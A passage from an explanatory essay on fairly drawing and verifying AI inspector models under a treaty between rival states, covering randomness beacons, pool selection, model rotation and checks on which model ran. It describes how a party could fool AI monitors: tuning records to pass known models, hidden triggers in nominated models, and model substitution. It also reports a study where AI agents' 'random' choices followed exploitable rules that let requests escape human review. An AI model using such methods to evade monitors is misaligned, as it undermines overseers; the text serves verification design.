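If X and Y can't agree on a beacon, they can combine two. Kelsey and colleagues designed the NIST format so that each value comes with a hash of a secret number, and the beacon reveals that number with its next value. For example, both beacons publish their values and hashes at noon, then reveal their secret numbers a minute later. The user checks the numbers against the hashes and then hashes everything together. As in the states' own commit-reveal draw, the result is random if at least one contributor is honest.

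X could therefore run one beacon and Y the other, and each would need to trust only its own. But a beacon's operator can still withhold its second value. Under Kelsey and colleagues' rules, the user then abandons the attempt, which brings back the last-revealer problem. The treaty could count a missing value from X's beacon as a refusal by X, and require all five models to be run.

The states could also add their own sealed numbers to a value from drand. They would commit to their numbers and open them before the agreed round's value is published. With an honest beacon, X gains nothing by refusing to open its number because it doesn't yet know the result. If X had secretly obtained the round's value from colluding operators, it could calculate the result after Y opened and then refuse. But X would have to corrupt a dozen operators to do this, and the rule about running all five models would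 make refusing useless.

### From a beacon value to an inspector

Before the draw, X and Y sign a short statement that names the beacon, a future round, the case number, and the pool in a fixed order from 0 for A to 4 for E. It also includes the exact formula and says what happens if the round never appears. X locks its records before the round is due. Once the beacon publishes the round's value, anyone can calculate

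inspector = hash(round value, case number) mod 5.

The hash is a very large whole number, and "mod 5" means the remainder after dividing it by 5, which depends only on the last digit. If the hash of the value for case X-014 ends in 7, the remainder is 2 and model C inspects X.

The remainders are not quite equally likely, but the difference is too small to matter. A 512-bit hash has 2⁵¹² possible values, which is one more than a multiple of five, so Model A gets one more value than each of the others, out of about 10¹⁵⁴.

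Including the case number gives each inspection its own draw, so many inspections can share a round. If X and Y both had inspections on the same day and used only the round's value, they would always get the same model. The case number also prevents a corrupt beacon operator from steering the draw without first learning the number, but this protection is weak because X could tell an accomplice the number.

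Kelsey and colleagues recommend hashing the whole statement together with the program that will make the selection. If the parties publish this hash before the round, nobody can change a rule later without being found out. The program must give the same answer every time from the same inputs, since the other side will rerun it to check.

### Trying again until the result suits

A party that can choose the other inputs after seeing the beacon's value can bias the draw, even if the beacon is fair. Suppose X may pick its own case number and waits until the round is public. It can then test one number after another, each with a 20% chance of selecting A. With 20 candidates, X has about a 99% chance of finding at least one that selects A (1 − 0.8²⁰). If the format is loose, X can also get several draws from the same number, because "X-14", "X-014" and "x-14" give unrelated hashes.

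Letting Y choose the round after it is published is just as dangerous. Quicknet publishes 20 rounds a minute, so one minute's rounds will almost always include one that selects the model Y wants. Reordering the list of models after the draw is even easier, since Y could move its favourite to the winning position.

The trick is hard to spot from the result alone, because the chosen inputs pass through the formula correctly. Outsiders need proof that the parties fixed the inputs before the round. If X and Y both sign the statement beforehand and keep copies, either can later show what it contained. For users who didn't publish a statement in advance, Kelsey and colleagues recommend a default time of noon on the day, or preferably noon on the first of the month. This leaves few times to choose from and makes an odd choice stand out, but X might still choose which month.

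Y could also get another draw by canceling inspections. If the draw for case 14 selects a lenient model, Y might cancel that case and open case 15. To prevent this, the parties could number cases in sequence and require every case with a draw to go ahead with the selected model. They also need a fixed rule for a beacon round that never appears, such as using the next round. A beacon's sole operator could claim an outage after seeing an unwelcome value, so the parties should treat repeated gaps from a single-operator beacon with suspicion.

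### When to hide the draw

Once the round is public, anyone who knows the case number can work out which model was chosen. This does little harm if X has already locked its records and the inspector will read them only once. Keeping the draw open is then simpler because both sides can check it immediately.

Keeping the draw secret is useful if X can still affect what the inspector sees. For example, X might have to explain unclear records, supply extra documents or let the inspector watch its data centre for a month. If X knows that C is the inspector, it can tune each answer to C. Likewise, if Y knows that C is the inspector and tends to misread one kind of purchase order as a violation, it can challenge as many of those orders as possible. In these cases, the draw should stay hidden from both states until the inspection ends.

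A *verifiable random function* uses a private key and a matching public key. The holder of the private key can compute an output for any input, together with a proof that the output is correct. Anyone with the public key can check the proof. Each input has only one output that passes the check, and someone who has neither the private key nor the proof can't tell that output from a random number.

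Suppose X and Y choose a trustee to hold the private key. The trustee publishes the public key before the states name a round. After the round appears, the trustee applies the function to the round's value and the case number, and divides the output by 5. The remainder selects the inspector, which starts work without either state learning its name. When the inspection ends, the trustee publishes the output and the proof. X and Y check them and repeat the division.

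The trustee can't foresee the draw because it doesn't know the beacon value in advance, and it can't lie about the result because no other output would pass the check. But it must fix its key before the round. Otherwise it could keep generating keys until one selected the model it wanted.

X might still recognise the hidden model from its questions or its speed. The parties could restrict questions to an agreed format and release answers at fixed times, but would have to test whether that is enough. They would also need to keep the trustee from telling either state which model it is. One way is to create and keep the key inside the sealed environment, so that no person sees it.

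### A leaked key or a silent trustee

If the private key leaks to X, X can calculate which inspector was drawn as soon as the beacon publishes the round. The draw is then no more secret than an ordinary public one, and it may be worse for Y, which doesn't know that X has the result. But X can't use the key to change the result, because only the original output is valid. It also can't predict the next draw unless it can predict the beacon. To limit the damage from a leak, the trustee can use a new key for each inspection and publish all the public keys in advance.

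A trustee can also refuse to publish the proof, perhaps because X has bribed it to cast doubt on a finding. *Timelock encryption* can force disclosure. It locks a message so nobody can read it until a chosen time. It works with quicknet because each round's signature depends only on the shared key and the round number. Anyone can work out today which round number the operators will sign next Friday at noon, and encrypt a message that only that signature will unlock. Once the operators publish the signature, everyone can read the message.

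Before the draw, the trustee would encrypt the private key for that inspection to a round after the inspection's deadline, and give both states the encrypted copy. When that round arrives, X and Y can decrypt the key and calculate the result themselves. If the trustee waited until after the draw, it could see the result and then refuse to provide the copy. Each inspection also needs its own key, because revealing a shared one would expose later draws.

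X and Y can't tell by looking at the encrypted copy whether it contains the right key. If it contains nonsense, they will learn that the trustee cheated, but they still won't be able to calculate the draw. The trustee could attach a mathematical proof that the contents are correct, or several trustees could hold shares of the key as a backup. The deadline is also inflexible, so the key comes out even if the inspection overruns.

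A timelock also depends on the beacon still running at the chosen round and on the operators not colluding to open the message early. In March 2023, the League launched fastnet, a network that supported timelock encryption. It soon found that fastnet's signatures didn't follow the technical standard, replaced the network with quicknet, and planned to shut fastnet down in early 2024. A message locked to a fastnet round after the shutdown might never have opened. X and Y should therefore use short locks and keep a second way to recover the key.

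### Why an AI should not make the draw

Experiments in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) suggest that it would be a mistake to tell an AI agent that manages the inspections to pick one of the five models at random. The researchers gave AI models invented customer requests, each with a long random identifier, and told them to choose about 1% at random, regardless of content, to send to a human reviewer.

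GPT-6 Sol selected 17 of 1,008 requests, all from the 18 whose identifiers, read as numbers, fell in the lowest 1% of the possible range. Anyone who knew this rule and could choose a request's identifier could keep that request from the reviewer by giving it a high one.

The pattern was less clear in an earlier batch of 1,008 requests. Sol selected nine, or 0.89%, which is close enough to the target that an auditor who checked only the selection rate would have seen nothing wrong. But five of the nine had identifiers in the lowest 1%, and the other four had low values in their last few digits. The first-digit rule held up in a later test, but the last-digit rule mostly did not.

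The other three models selected too few requests. In the earlier batch, GPT-6 Luna selected four, Claude Sonnet 5 selected two, and Gemini 3.8 Flash selected none. When the researchers told the models not to use the identifier or any other part of the request, none of the four selected any of its 96 requests.

Asking several AIs to draw separately may not help. In another task, copies of Sol in groups of four each decided whether to take part in an activity, with a target of one in three taking part. The researchers told them to choose at random and independently, but when all four saw the same identifier, they made the same choice in 61% of groups, compared with 18% expected from independent choices. Models from different companies can also use similar rules. On a set of specially chosen identifiers, Sol and the Gemini models agreed at least 91% of the time, compared with 53% expected by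 chance. So if X's AI and Y's AI both picked model C for case X-014, their agreement would be poor evidence of a fair draw.

Ezaki and colleagues didn't ask the models to choose one inspector from five, and a model might follow a different rule for that task, or no rule. But X could find out which inspector the AI usually picks by running its own copy many times on the next case number. If X could influence the case number, it could look for a number that usually leads the AI to pick A.

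All four models did much better when the researchers supplied a random number with each request. Each model followed the number correctly in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. Only six of the numbers called for a review, and every model selected all six, but Ezaki and colleagues consider six too few to show that the models would handle rare selections reliably in practice. The researchers favour generating the random numbers in trusted code. X and Y can run the whole draw in code, because the formula takes only a few lines and needs no AI. If an agent manages the inspection, the program can give it the name of the chosen model.

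## Who decides which models are in the pool, and when they change?

The program that uses a beacon value to pick an inspector works equally well on any list of models. If X fills the list with models that miss hidden training runs, X will pass nearly every inspection, even though every draw is fair and both states can confirm that. The states therefore need rules for who can add and remove models, and for how long a model stays on the list.

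### A fair draw from a weakened pool

Suppose X and Y start with eight candidates. Three are strict and catch 90% of disguised training runs. The other five catch 10%. A draw from all eight at equal odds would catch X with probability (3 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1)/8 = 0.40, twice the 0.2 needed to deter it when the gain is 1 and the penalty 4. But the treaty lets each state strike candidates without giving a reason, and X strikes the strict ones:

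| Models X strikes | Strict models left | Chance of a catch | X's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 8 | 0.40 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 2 of 7 | 0.33 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 1 of 6 | 0.23 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0 of 5 | 0.10 | +0.5 |

After three strikes, only the five lenient models remain, and they are labelled A to E. X can now expect to gain by cheating, even though each model has exactly a 20% chance of selection, nobody can predict the draw, and Y can recompute it afterwards and get the same answer.

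Giving Y three strikes as well doesn't help. Y can remove three lenient models, but the two that remain are lenient too, so the chance of a catch is still 0.10. Y may not want to remove lenient models anyway, because the same pool inspects Y, and if Y is also tempted to cheat, it will want the strict models gone. Even with only two strikes each, the two states could then remove all three strict models between them.

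Y also can't treat X's strikes as evidence of guilt. Even an honest state has a reason to strike strict models, since they often raise more false alarms.

### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, gives states a veto of this kind. Under its standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA needs a state's consent to each inspector. The state can object when the IAEA proposes someone or at any later time, and the IAEA must then propose somebody else. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the IAEA's Director General can refer the matter to its Board of Governors.

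In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, wrote the same day in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023) that Iran had removed about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it, and that those removed had unique knowledge of enrichment technology. He conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted this, but condemned it as disproportionate and unprecedented and asked Iran to reconsider. Iran's foreign ministry called it retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Two months later, Grossi still called it a "very serious blow" to the Agency's work, as Reuters reported in *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023).

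Whatever Iran's motive, it objected to inspectors who had already worked at its enrichment plants, so it knew whom it was removing. X could likewise wait until model B flags something and then strike B. The treaty can prevent that by allowing strikes only before the states lock the pool. It should also limit the number of strikes, because otherwise X could reject one replacement after another until Y offered a lenient one.

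### The court that ran out of judges

The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which heard appeals in trade disputes, came closer to a pool with a random draw. It had seven members, three of whom heard each case in rotation, according to Wikipedia's *Appellate Body*. Under Rule 6 of its working procedures, the choice was also supposed to take account of random selection and unpredictability. Seven members make 35 possible groups of three, so a government could not count on getting the judges it preferred.

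The weak point was how members joined the Appellate Body, because each appointment needed a consensus of the WTO's governments. *The Uniqueness of WTO Court Elections as Compared to other Multilateral Courts* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2020) argues that no other international court has such a rule, and that the rule explains why a single country could disrupt this one. The United States blocked new appointments while the existing members' terms ran out. By December 2019, fewer than three members were left, too few to hear new appeals. The last member's term ended in November 2020, leaving nobody to select even though the rules for a fair selection were still in force.

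Before that, the United States had used the veto against one judge, opposing a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea in 2016. *Application of the Judicial Trilemma to the WTO Dispute Settlement System* quotes the US complaint that he had spent too much time at hearings on questions that were not under appeal. Chang returned in 2022 through a lottery. The European Union and Turkey had agreed on their own appeal procedure, and because the two of them could agree on a list, they did not need everyone else's consent. They would draw three arbitrators at random, with representatives of both sides in the room, as the same blog explained in *Follow-Up on the First DSU Article 25 Appeal* (2022). Chang was one of the three drawn, according to the blog's *Arbitrators Selected in DSU Article 25 Arbitration Appeal* (2022).

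X and Y have to decide what happens when they can't agree on a list. If old models retire on schedule and each new one needs both signatures, either state can empty the pool by refusing to sign. If the old models stay until the states agree, the pool becomes outdated and X gets more time to learn the models in it. It would be better if a model that both states have already tested entered the pool automatically when the deadline passed. The states shouldn't assume that a state that blocks new models will eventually give in. In June 2024, the United States was still questioning whether the WTO needed an appeal stage, according to *Breaking the Impasse of Appointing Members of the WTO Appellate Body*.

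### Nominations, certificates and tests

Letting each side nominate models does less damage than letting each side strike them, because a bad nomination spoils only one place in the pool, while a strike can remove the model a side fears most. Suppose X names two models, Y names two, and they choose the fifth together. At worst, X's nominees never catch X, perhaps because X has secretly trained them to clear any record that contains a certain phrase. If X can't pass the other three, its chance of being caught is still 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

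Y's nominees pose the opposite risk. If Y had trained its two models to flag every record from X, an honest X would face a false accusation in at least 40% of inspections. So nomination needs some check on the nominees.

A neutral body could do the checking, but rivals have rarely set one up for a bilateral agreement. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) classifies 99 inspection arrangements in arms-control agreements. In 58 of the 61 bilateral ones, the parties inspected each other. Of the multilateral ones, 47% used an institution, either existing or created by the treaty. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) draws on the same database and argues that a neutral secretariat's findings would be harder for states to dismiss as political. That seems right, but states would then disagree about who appoints the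 secretariat, the issue that deadlocked the WTO.

X and Y can replace the vote with a shared qualification test that admits any candidate that catches enough planted violations and flags few enough clean records. If they had required a detection rate of at least 50% in the earlier example, the five lenient candidates would have failed and the three strict ones would have formed the pool. X and Y would then know that they had too few good models and needed to look for more.

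X will then try to influence the test instead, by arguing that it should leave out certain kinds of violation. That is still an improvement, because X has to argue from records that Y can read. The states could also keep a right to object, provided the objecting side must show the model making mistakes. On balance, the safest combination for two states that distrust each other seems to be free nomination, a test for every nominee and no strikes without cause.

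### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A party that controls an auditor's income may not need a veto. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly audit, and for most of the system's history they chose and paid the auditor. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, but the plant chose the next firm, so it could keep looking for lenient ones. Some audits sold for less than the measurements would have cost.

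Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half carried on as before. The researchers changed several things for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
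- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to do this. The plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants improved most. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement in reporting didn't come merely from using more honest firms.

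The experiment can't show how much of this was due to random assignment, because all 233 plants that received it also got the rest of the package. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory work may still invent the readings, and one nobody checks may take a bribe. Back-checks without random assignment would also be weak, because plants would keep hiring auditors with a reputation for leniency. The researchers have some evidence, though not from the randomization, that paying auditors for accuracy helped separately in the second year.

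The company that supplies an AI model may earn a fee, though the model itself does not. If X has a say in whose models enter the pool, suppliers who want the business have a reason to build lenient ones, even if the draw is fair. X and Y could also copy the other parts of the package by paying every supplier from a joint fund, having the trusted human team repeat a random share of inspections, and paying more for models whose findings prove accurate.

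### Who picks the auditor in Illinois and California

Two American states passed laws on AI audits in 2026, and both let the company choose its auditor. According to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the only state that requires independent audits of large developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that use the most computing power. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must retain an auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor must be competent, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

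Those are sensible safeguards, but the auditor still depends on the developer for next year's contract. The audit provisions set no limit on how often a developer may rehire the same firm. Gujarat's old system also had strict rules on paper, including the power to decertify auditors who filed false reports, but auditors still filed them.

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, creates something like a pool of inspectors, but no random draw. By 2028, a state agency must develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows these organizations to accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, but not payment that depends on the findings. The law doesn't require any company to hire one. CIO Dive reports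 that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

| | Who may audit | Who picks the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Firms certified by the regulator | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat, experiment | Firms certified by the regulator | Random assignment | A central fund |
| Illinois | Any competent firm without a financial interest | The developer | The developer |
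| California | For designated audits, organisations approved by the state | The company, if it wants an audit | Usually the company |

California could add a draw with only a modest amendment, since the state will already have a list. Making the audits compulsory and paying for them centrally would be much harder politically, and the Gujarat experiment does not show that a draw would achieve much without those two changes.

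### Open pools, sealed pools and reserves

Once X and Y have a good pool, X can start learning how to beat it. How fast it learns depends on its access to the models.

In an *open pool*, both states hold copies of every model and can test them as much as they like. This makes an open pool the easiest to trust but also the easiest to tune against. In a *sealed pool*, the models run only inside the sealed environment, and the states know them by their fingerprints and test scores. In the earlier example, where 4% of violations get past all five models, X could make the roughly 70 attempts it needs in an afternoon if it had its own copies. If the models are sealed and the treaty allows X ten trial records a year, X has about a one-in-three chance of finding such a violation in the first year.

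Sealing protects the pool less than you would expect from these numbers. Tricks that fool one model often fool others, so X can practise on public models that resemble the sealed ones. And if a company in Y built the sealed models, X will suspect that Y has kept a copy.

A *reserve* is a compromise between the two. Models A to E are open, while F and G have passed the test and stay sealed until the states need them. X can examine its current inspectors but can't practise against the next ones. A reserve also helps in an emergency: if someone publishes a trick that defeats C, the states can replace it with F the same day instead of negotiating for months. But they can't keep F in reserve for long. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pace of change in AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months, so a model held for three years may be a poor match for the records it has to read.

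### How long a model should stay

Regular replacement limits the time X has to study each model. Suppose X needs six months with a model to find out how to pass it, and can then write records that pass every model it has studied. The states replace the oldest of the five models at regular intervals:

| Months between replacements | Months each model serves | Models X hasn't learned yet | Chance of a catch |
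|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 15 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 30 | 1 | 0.18 |
| No replacement | No limit | 0 | 0 |

To keep the chance of a catch above 0.2 at all times, the states have to replace at least two models in the time X needs to learn one. If better tools let X learn a model in three months instead of six, replacing one every three months is no longer enough.

Replacing all five models together every 15 months would produce the same average, 0.36, but a much worse schedule. X would face a 0.90 chance of being caught for the first six months and no chance for the next nine, so it would wait until the first six months had passed.

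X can start learning a model as soon as X has access to it, which may be long before the model joins the pool. If F has been on public sale for a year, X has already learned it. F also has to differ from the model it replaces, or X's old tricks may still work.

Frequent replacement means losing experienced inspectors. The organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention limits its staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it already loses expertise as a result. When C retires, the states lose an inspector whose habits and typical mistakes they know from many cases, and they gain one with no record.

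### What a newcomer has to prove

Before F enters the pool, its supplier should hand over the fingerprint of the exact version. The states should open the test only after that. Each state has contributed sealed records to the test, some clean and some with planted violations. If the states opened it first, the supplier could train F on the answers.

The test has to be fairly large. If F reads 99 clean records without a false alarm, the states can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate on such records is below 3%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, they need F to read 299 without a false alarm. These figures hold only if the test records resemble the real ones, and X and Y will probably argue about whether they do.

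A high overall score isn't enough, because F might catch only what the other models already catch. Suppose the test contains 1,000 planted violations and 40 of them get past every model in the current pool. A candidate that catches 15 of those 40 may be worth more than one that scores higher overall and catches none of them.

No test can prove that F lacks a hidden trigger, since nobody can try every possible phrase. The states can reduce the danger by preferring suppliers that neither controls. They can also give F a trial period in which it reads old records inside the sealed environment and its findings have no consequences. Neither precaution would eliminate a trigger that only X knows, which is one reason to limit the share of the pool that X nominates.

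### Reading old records with new inspectors

New models can also read old records. The 2026 draft system for rival states, described in the first section, proposes re-examining X's stored records with newer software. X would then have to write records today that will pass inspection by models that don't exist yet.

Suppose all five current models would miss X's violation, so it goes undetected whichever one is drawn. If a new model re-reads the records in each of the next three years, and each has an independent 30% chance of catching the violation, the chance that X is caught is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The chance may be lower in practice, because new models can miss the same things the old ones missed.

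A late catch also deters less than an early one. In the earlier formula, X loses its gain when it is caught. If the catch comes years later, X has already enjoyed the gain, so its average result is g − pF. The threshold then rises from g/(g + F) to g/F, or from 0.2 to 0.25. If Y's power to punish has halved by then, the threshold is 0.5. If the hidden training run has given X a decisive lead, a finding three years later may not matter to it.

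One drawback of re-screening for an honest X is that no clean result is ever final. With the false-alarm rate assumed earlier, re-reading each year's records once raises the chance of at least one false accusation over ten yearly inspections from 26% to 46%. If the states re-read the whole archive every year, the ten years involve 55 screenings and the chance is 81%. Y could make this worse by trying one new model after another until one flags something. The treaty should therefore fix the date and number of re-screenings in advance, choose the model by the usual draw, and require a second opinion before a late flag becomes an accusation.

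Re-screening also puts confidentiality at risk. X has to keep years of code, logs and customer data that it might otherwise have deleted, and spies or disloyal employees could steal them. Every new model is also new software inside the sealed environment, which creates another chance of a leak. Even a deliberate malfunction can pass one bit of information to Y, so under the draft design the two sides agree on how many faults they will tolerate before they become suspicious. Y might also want to use old records to answer new questions, so the treaty would have to limit each re-screening to the rules in force when X made the records.

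If missing records carried no penalty, a guilty X could escape all this by claiming that the archive was lost in an accident. The states would therefore have to treat a missing record much like a refusal to open a number in the draw, and require X to keep copies at several sites. A fixed retention period, perhaps five years, would limit both drawbacks, because X could destroy the records when the period ended and both states would know from the start when a clean result becomes final.

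## What can each party check after an inspection?

After model C has read the records in case X-014 and returned "no breach found", Y may still doubt the result, because somebody could have run a more lenient model under C's name or shown C a cleaned-up copy of the records. If C had reported a breach, X would have doubts of its own. Both states can settle most of these doubts by checking, in order, the agreed pool, the beacon round, the selection formula, the model that ran, and the record of what it read and concluded.

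### A fingerprint of the whole pool

Before the draw, both states sign a hash of the pool. The hash has to cover everything that could change a verdict, not only the models' weights (the billions of numbers that training produces). For example, if C flags records with a suspicion score above 70 out of 100, raising that threshold to 90 would make C more lenient without changing its weights. Editing C's instructions or compressing its weights to save memory could also change what it flags.

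*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a similar record for a market in which strangers rent out their computers to run AI models. Before each job, the operator signs a record of the model's hash, the software versions, the settings and a salted hash of the input. The record also specifies which future round of public randomness will decide whether anyone audits the job. The customer and the computer's owner each keep a copy, so the operator can't change the terms undetected. X and Y could use nearly the same list, adding the instructions and the threshold.

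The states can make the pool hash by hashing each file separately and then hashing the list of results. If somebody swaps a file, the final hash changes, and the list shows which file is different. But a matching hash shows only that the files haven't changed since the states signed it, so it won't reveal a hidden trigger that C already contained.

### Letting a lottery choose the test

Once the hash has fixed C, the states can also check claims about how well C performs. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, suggest choosing the test with a later lottery result or beacon value. A public program turns that number into a set of test items, so anyone can generate the same set. The model's owner can't have trained C on those items, because nobody knew the number until after C was fixed.

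The owner runs the whole test once, and each auditor rechecks a small part. The owner needs on the order of 10,000 items, and each auditor on the order of 100, to confirm a claimed error rate to within about one percentage point. For a margin of g, the owner's number grows in proportion to 1/g² and each auditor's in proportion to 1/g.

Couteau and colleagues assume that the owner can't change the model after learning the test. The pool hash helps meet that condition if the states can also show that the hashed model is the one that ran. The test logs are invented, so C's score on them may not carry over to real ones. The two sides also have to grade answers in much the same way. If they disagree completely on 1% of the items, the method needs a margin of more than two percentage points. After the Hot Lotto fraud, X and Y would be wise to prefer a beacon with several operators to a lottery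 with one.

### Recomputing the draw

The next item on the trail is the statement, signed by both states, that names the beacon round. Neither state can change it alone, but if Y dislikes the model that the round selects, it could claim that case X-014 never existed.

Lin and Zhang's system has a public log to which the operator can only add entries. Anyone can check that an entry is in the log and that a later version contains everything in an earlier one. If Y deleted a case, X could prove it by comparing the two versions. Every job in the system must also end with either a signed receipt or a record of why it stopped. X and Y could apply the same rule to inspections, so that a case without a verdict would count as an open dispute.

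The selection formula is the easiest part to check. Both states put the beacon value and the case number into the formula and see whether it gives C. If somebody ran D instead and reported that D was used, a single recomputation would reveal the substitution.

Outsiders couldn't check how Brazil's Supreme Court assigned cases in this way. Brazilian law requires courts to distribute cases by an electronic draw and to make the process public. But as of 2020 the court had refused repeated requests for details of its software, according to *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (Silva, Simplicio and colleagues, 2020). If a sensitive case went to a judge who suited one side, the public couldn't tell whether the draw had been manipulated.

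Silva and colleagues propose that interested parties, such as the prosecutor, the defence lawyer and the bar council, run the draw by commit-reveal. Each commitment also covers the draw's unique number, the list of participants and the ordered list of candidates. An auditor can repeat the draw from the participants' published messages, without examining anyone's software or hardware.

### What counting the results can miss

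Without those messages, an outsider can only count how often each model comes up. Suppose a cheat has rigged the draw so that A comes up 30% of the time instead of 20%. The usual test accuses a fair draw 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of noticing the rigged one, it needs about

((1.96√(0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84√(0.3 × 0.7)) / 0.1)² ≈ 137 draws.

At one inspection a month, that would take more than 11 years. If the tester doesn't know which model the cheat favours, the test has to cover all five and needs about 200 draws to keep the same overall rate of false accusations.

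A patient cheat would be even harder to catch. If X forces the draw to A only once in every 20 inspections, when it has something to hide, A's share rises from 20% to 24%. The test would then need about 820 draws. It would probably never detect the encrypted-counter trick described earlier. Even if the test found a bias, it wouldn't show which draws X had rigged. Recomputing a draw gives a definite answer for that draw, even if it is the first one.

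Statistics are more useful for testing the program before the states adopt it. If the formula contains a mistake, everyone who recomputes the draw will repeat it and get the same answer. Silva and colleagues' paper contains such a mistake. One passage allows each participant to pick any number from zero to the number of candidates, but a later passage correctly sets the maximum at one less.

With five models, X and Y would then each pick a number from 0 to 5. Both 0 and 5 leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 5, so model A would come up about 22% of the time instead of 20%. Noticing this from real inspections would take about 2,600 draws. But X and Y could simulate a million draws on an ordinary computer before signing anything, and the extra 2 percentage points would be obvious.

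### Did model C really run?

The formula shows that C should have run, but somebody may have run another model and labelled its answer as C's. Customers who pay for AI models already face this problem. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues, who tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that the answers from 11 were statistically incompatible with the original weights. That doesn't prove deliberate fraud, but providers do have a financial motive to substitute a smaller or compressed model, which is much cheaper to run.

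*One Token Is Enough* explores identifying a model by how often it gives each one-word answer to trivial questions. The method suits a customer who can only send questions and read replies. It would give Y only weak evidence, because a cheat who recognised the test questions could send them to C while sending X's records to another model. Y therefore needs evidence from the inspection itself.

With *attestation*, the chip that ran the inspection signs a statement identifying the program and model it loaded. Y checks the signature and compares the model's hash with the one in the pool. This takes little extra computing, but someone who extracted the chip's signing key could sign false statements that look genuine. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya's design for rival states, therefore doesn't rely on attestation alone. Cankaya doubts that states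 will trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own governments.

### Running the inspection again

Y can avoid trusting the original chip by running C again on its own machine inside the sealed environment. If somebody used a different model the first time, the two results should differ. But two runs of the same model can also differ, because computers round numbers and the order of operations affects the rounding.

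A calculator that keeps only three significant digits can get different totals from the same numbers, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips round too, and they add up long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. A tiny difference in a total can change which word comes next when two are nearly tied, and all the text after it may change.

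The operator can record enough detail to reproduce the rounding exactly. Cankaya lists the type of chip, the exact weights, how the chips shared the work, the software versions, and the *batch size*, which is the number of requests processed together. Only the batch size changes during a run, so the operator only has to log that number at each step. Cankaya has reproduced the exact arithmetic of a small model, Qwen3 4B, but the software is a proof of concept and not yet optimized for speed.

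The states can also allow for small differences between runs. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, and a number called a *seed* determines those choices. *DiFR* (2025) describes a check in which the second run uses the same seed, so an unaltered copy of the model will choose almost the same words. The check measures how far the original text departs from the second run's choices. It can tell a model with weights compressed to 4 bits from the original after 300 tokens, or pieces of words. Given one run of each kind, it rates the compressed run as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time.

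The verdict "No breach found" is much too short for such a test, and a substitute could easily give the same one. The sealed environment should therefore keep all the notes C wrote while reviewing the records. Y's machine can check those notes without showing them to Y's officials.

### Proofs from the original run

Some methods let the machine that ran C prove it without a second run. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check only a small random part of the calculation. A neural network works in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up, and applies a fixed function φ:

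value of unit j = φ(sum of weight × value, over all the units that feed into j).

The machine first commits to every value in the calculation. Y then picks a random unit in the last layer, asks for the values that feed into it, and checks the sum using C's weights. Next, Y randomly picks one of the units that supplied those values, checks it in the same way, and continues back to the input. If the values came from another model, they shouldn't fit C's weights.

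Checking a whole path works better than checking scattered units, because different models may calculate similar values in their early layers. Anchuri and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and found that, by their measure, the difference grew from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last.

Their formal guarantee covers only a cheat who runs a clearly different model and hands over that model's real values. It wouldn't cover a copy of C that behaves normally except when a record contains a secret phrase. A cheat might also invent values that fit C's weights. Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge values this way for the chat version of Llama and failed in about 3.5 million checks, but they used prompts of at most ten tokens and only a few forgery methods. The method also reveals some of the values inside the calculation, which disclose something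 about the model and might disclose something about X's records.

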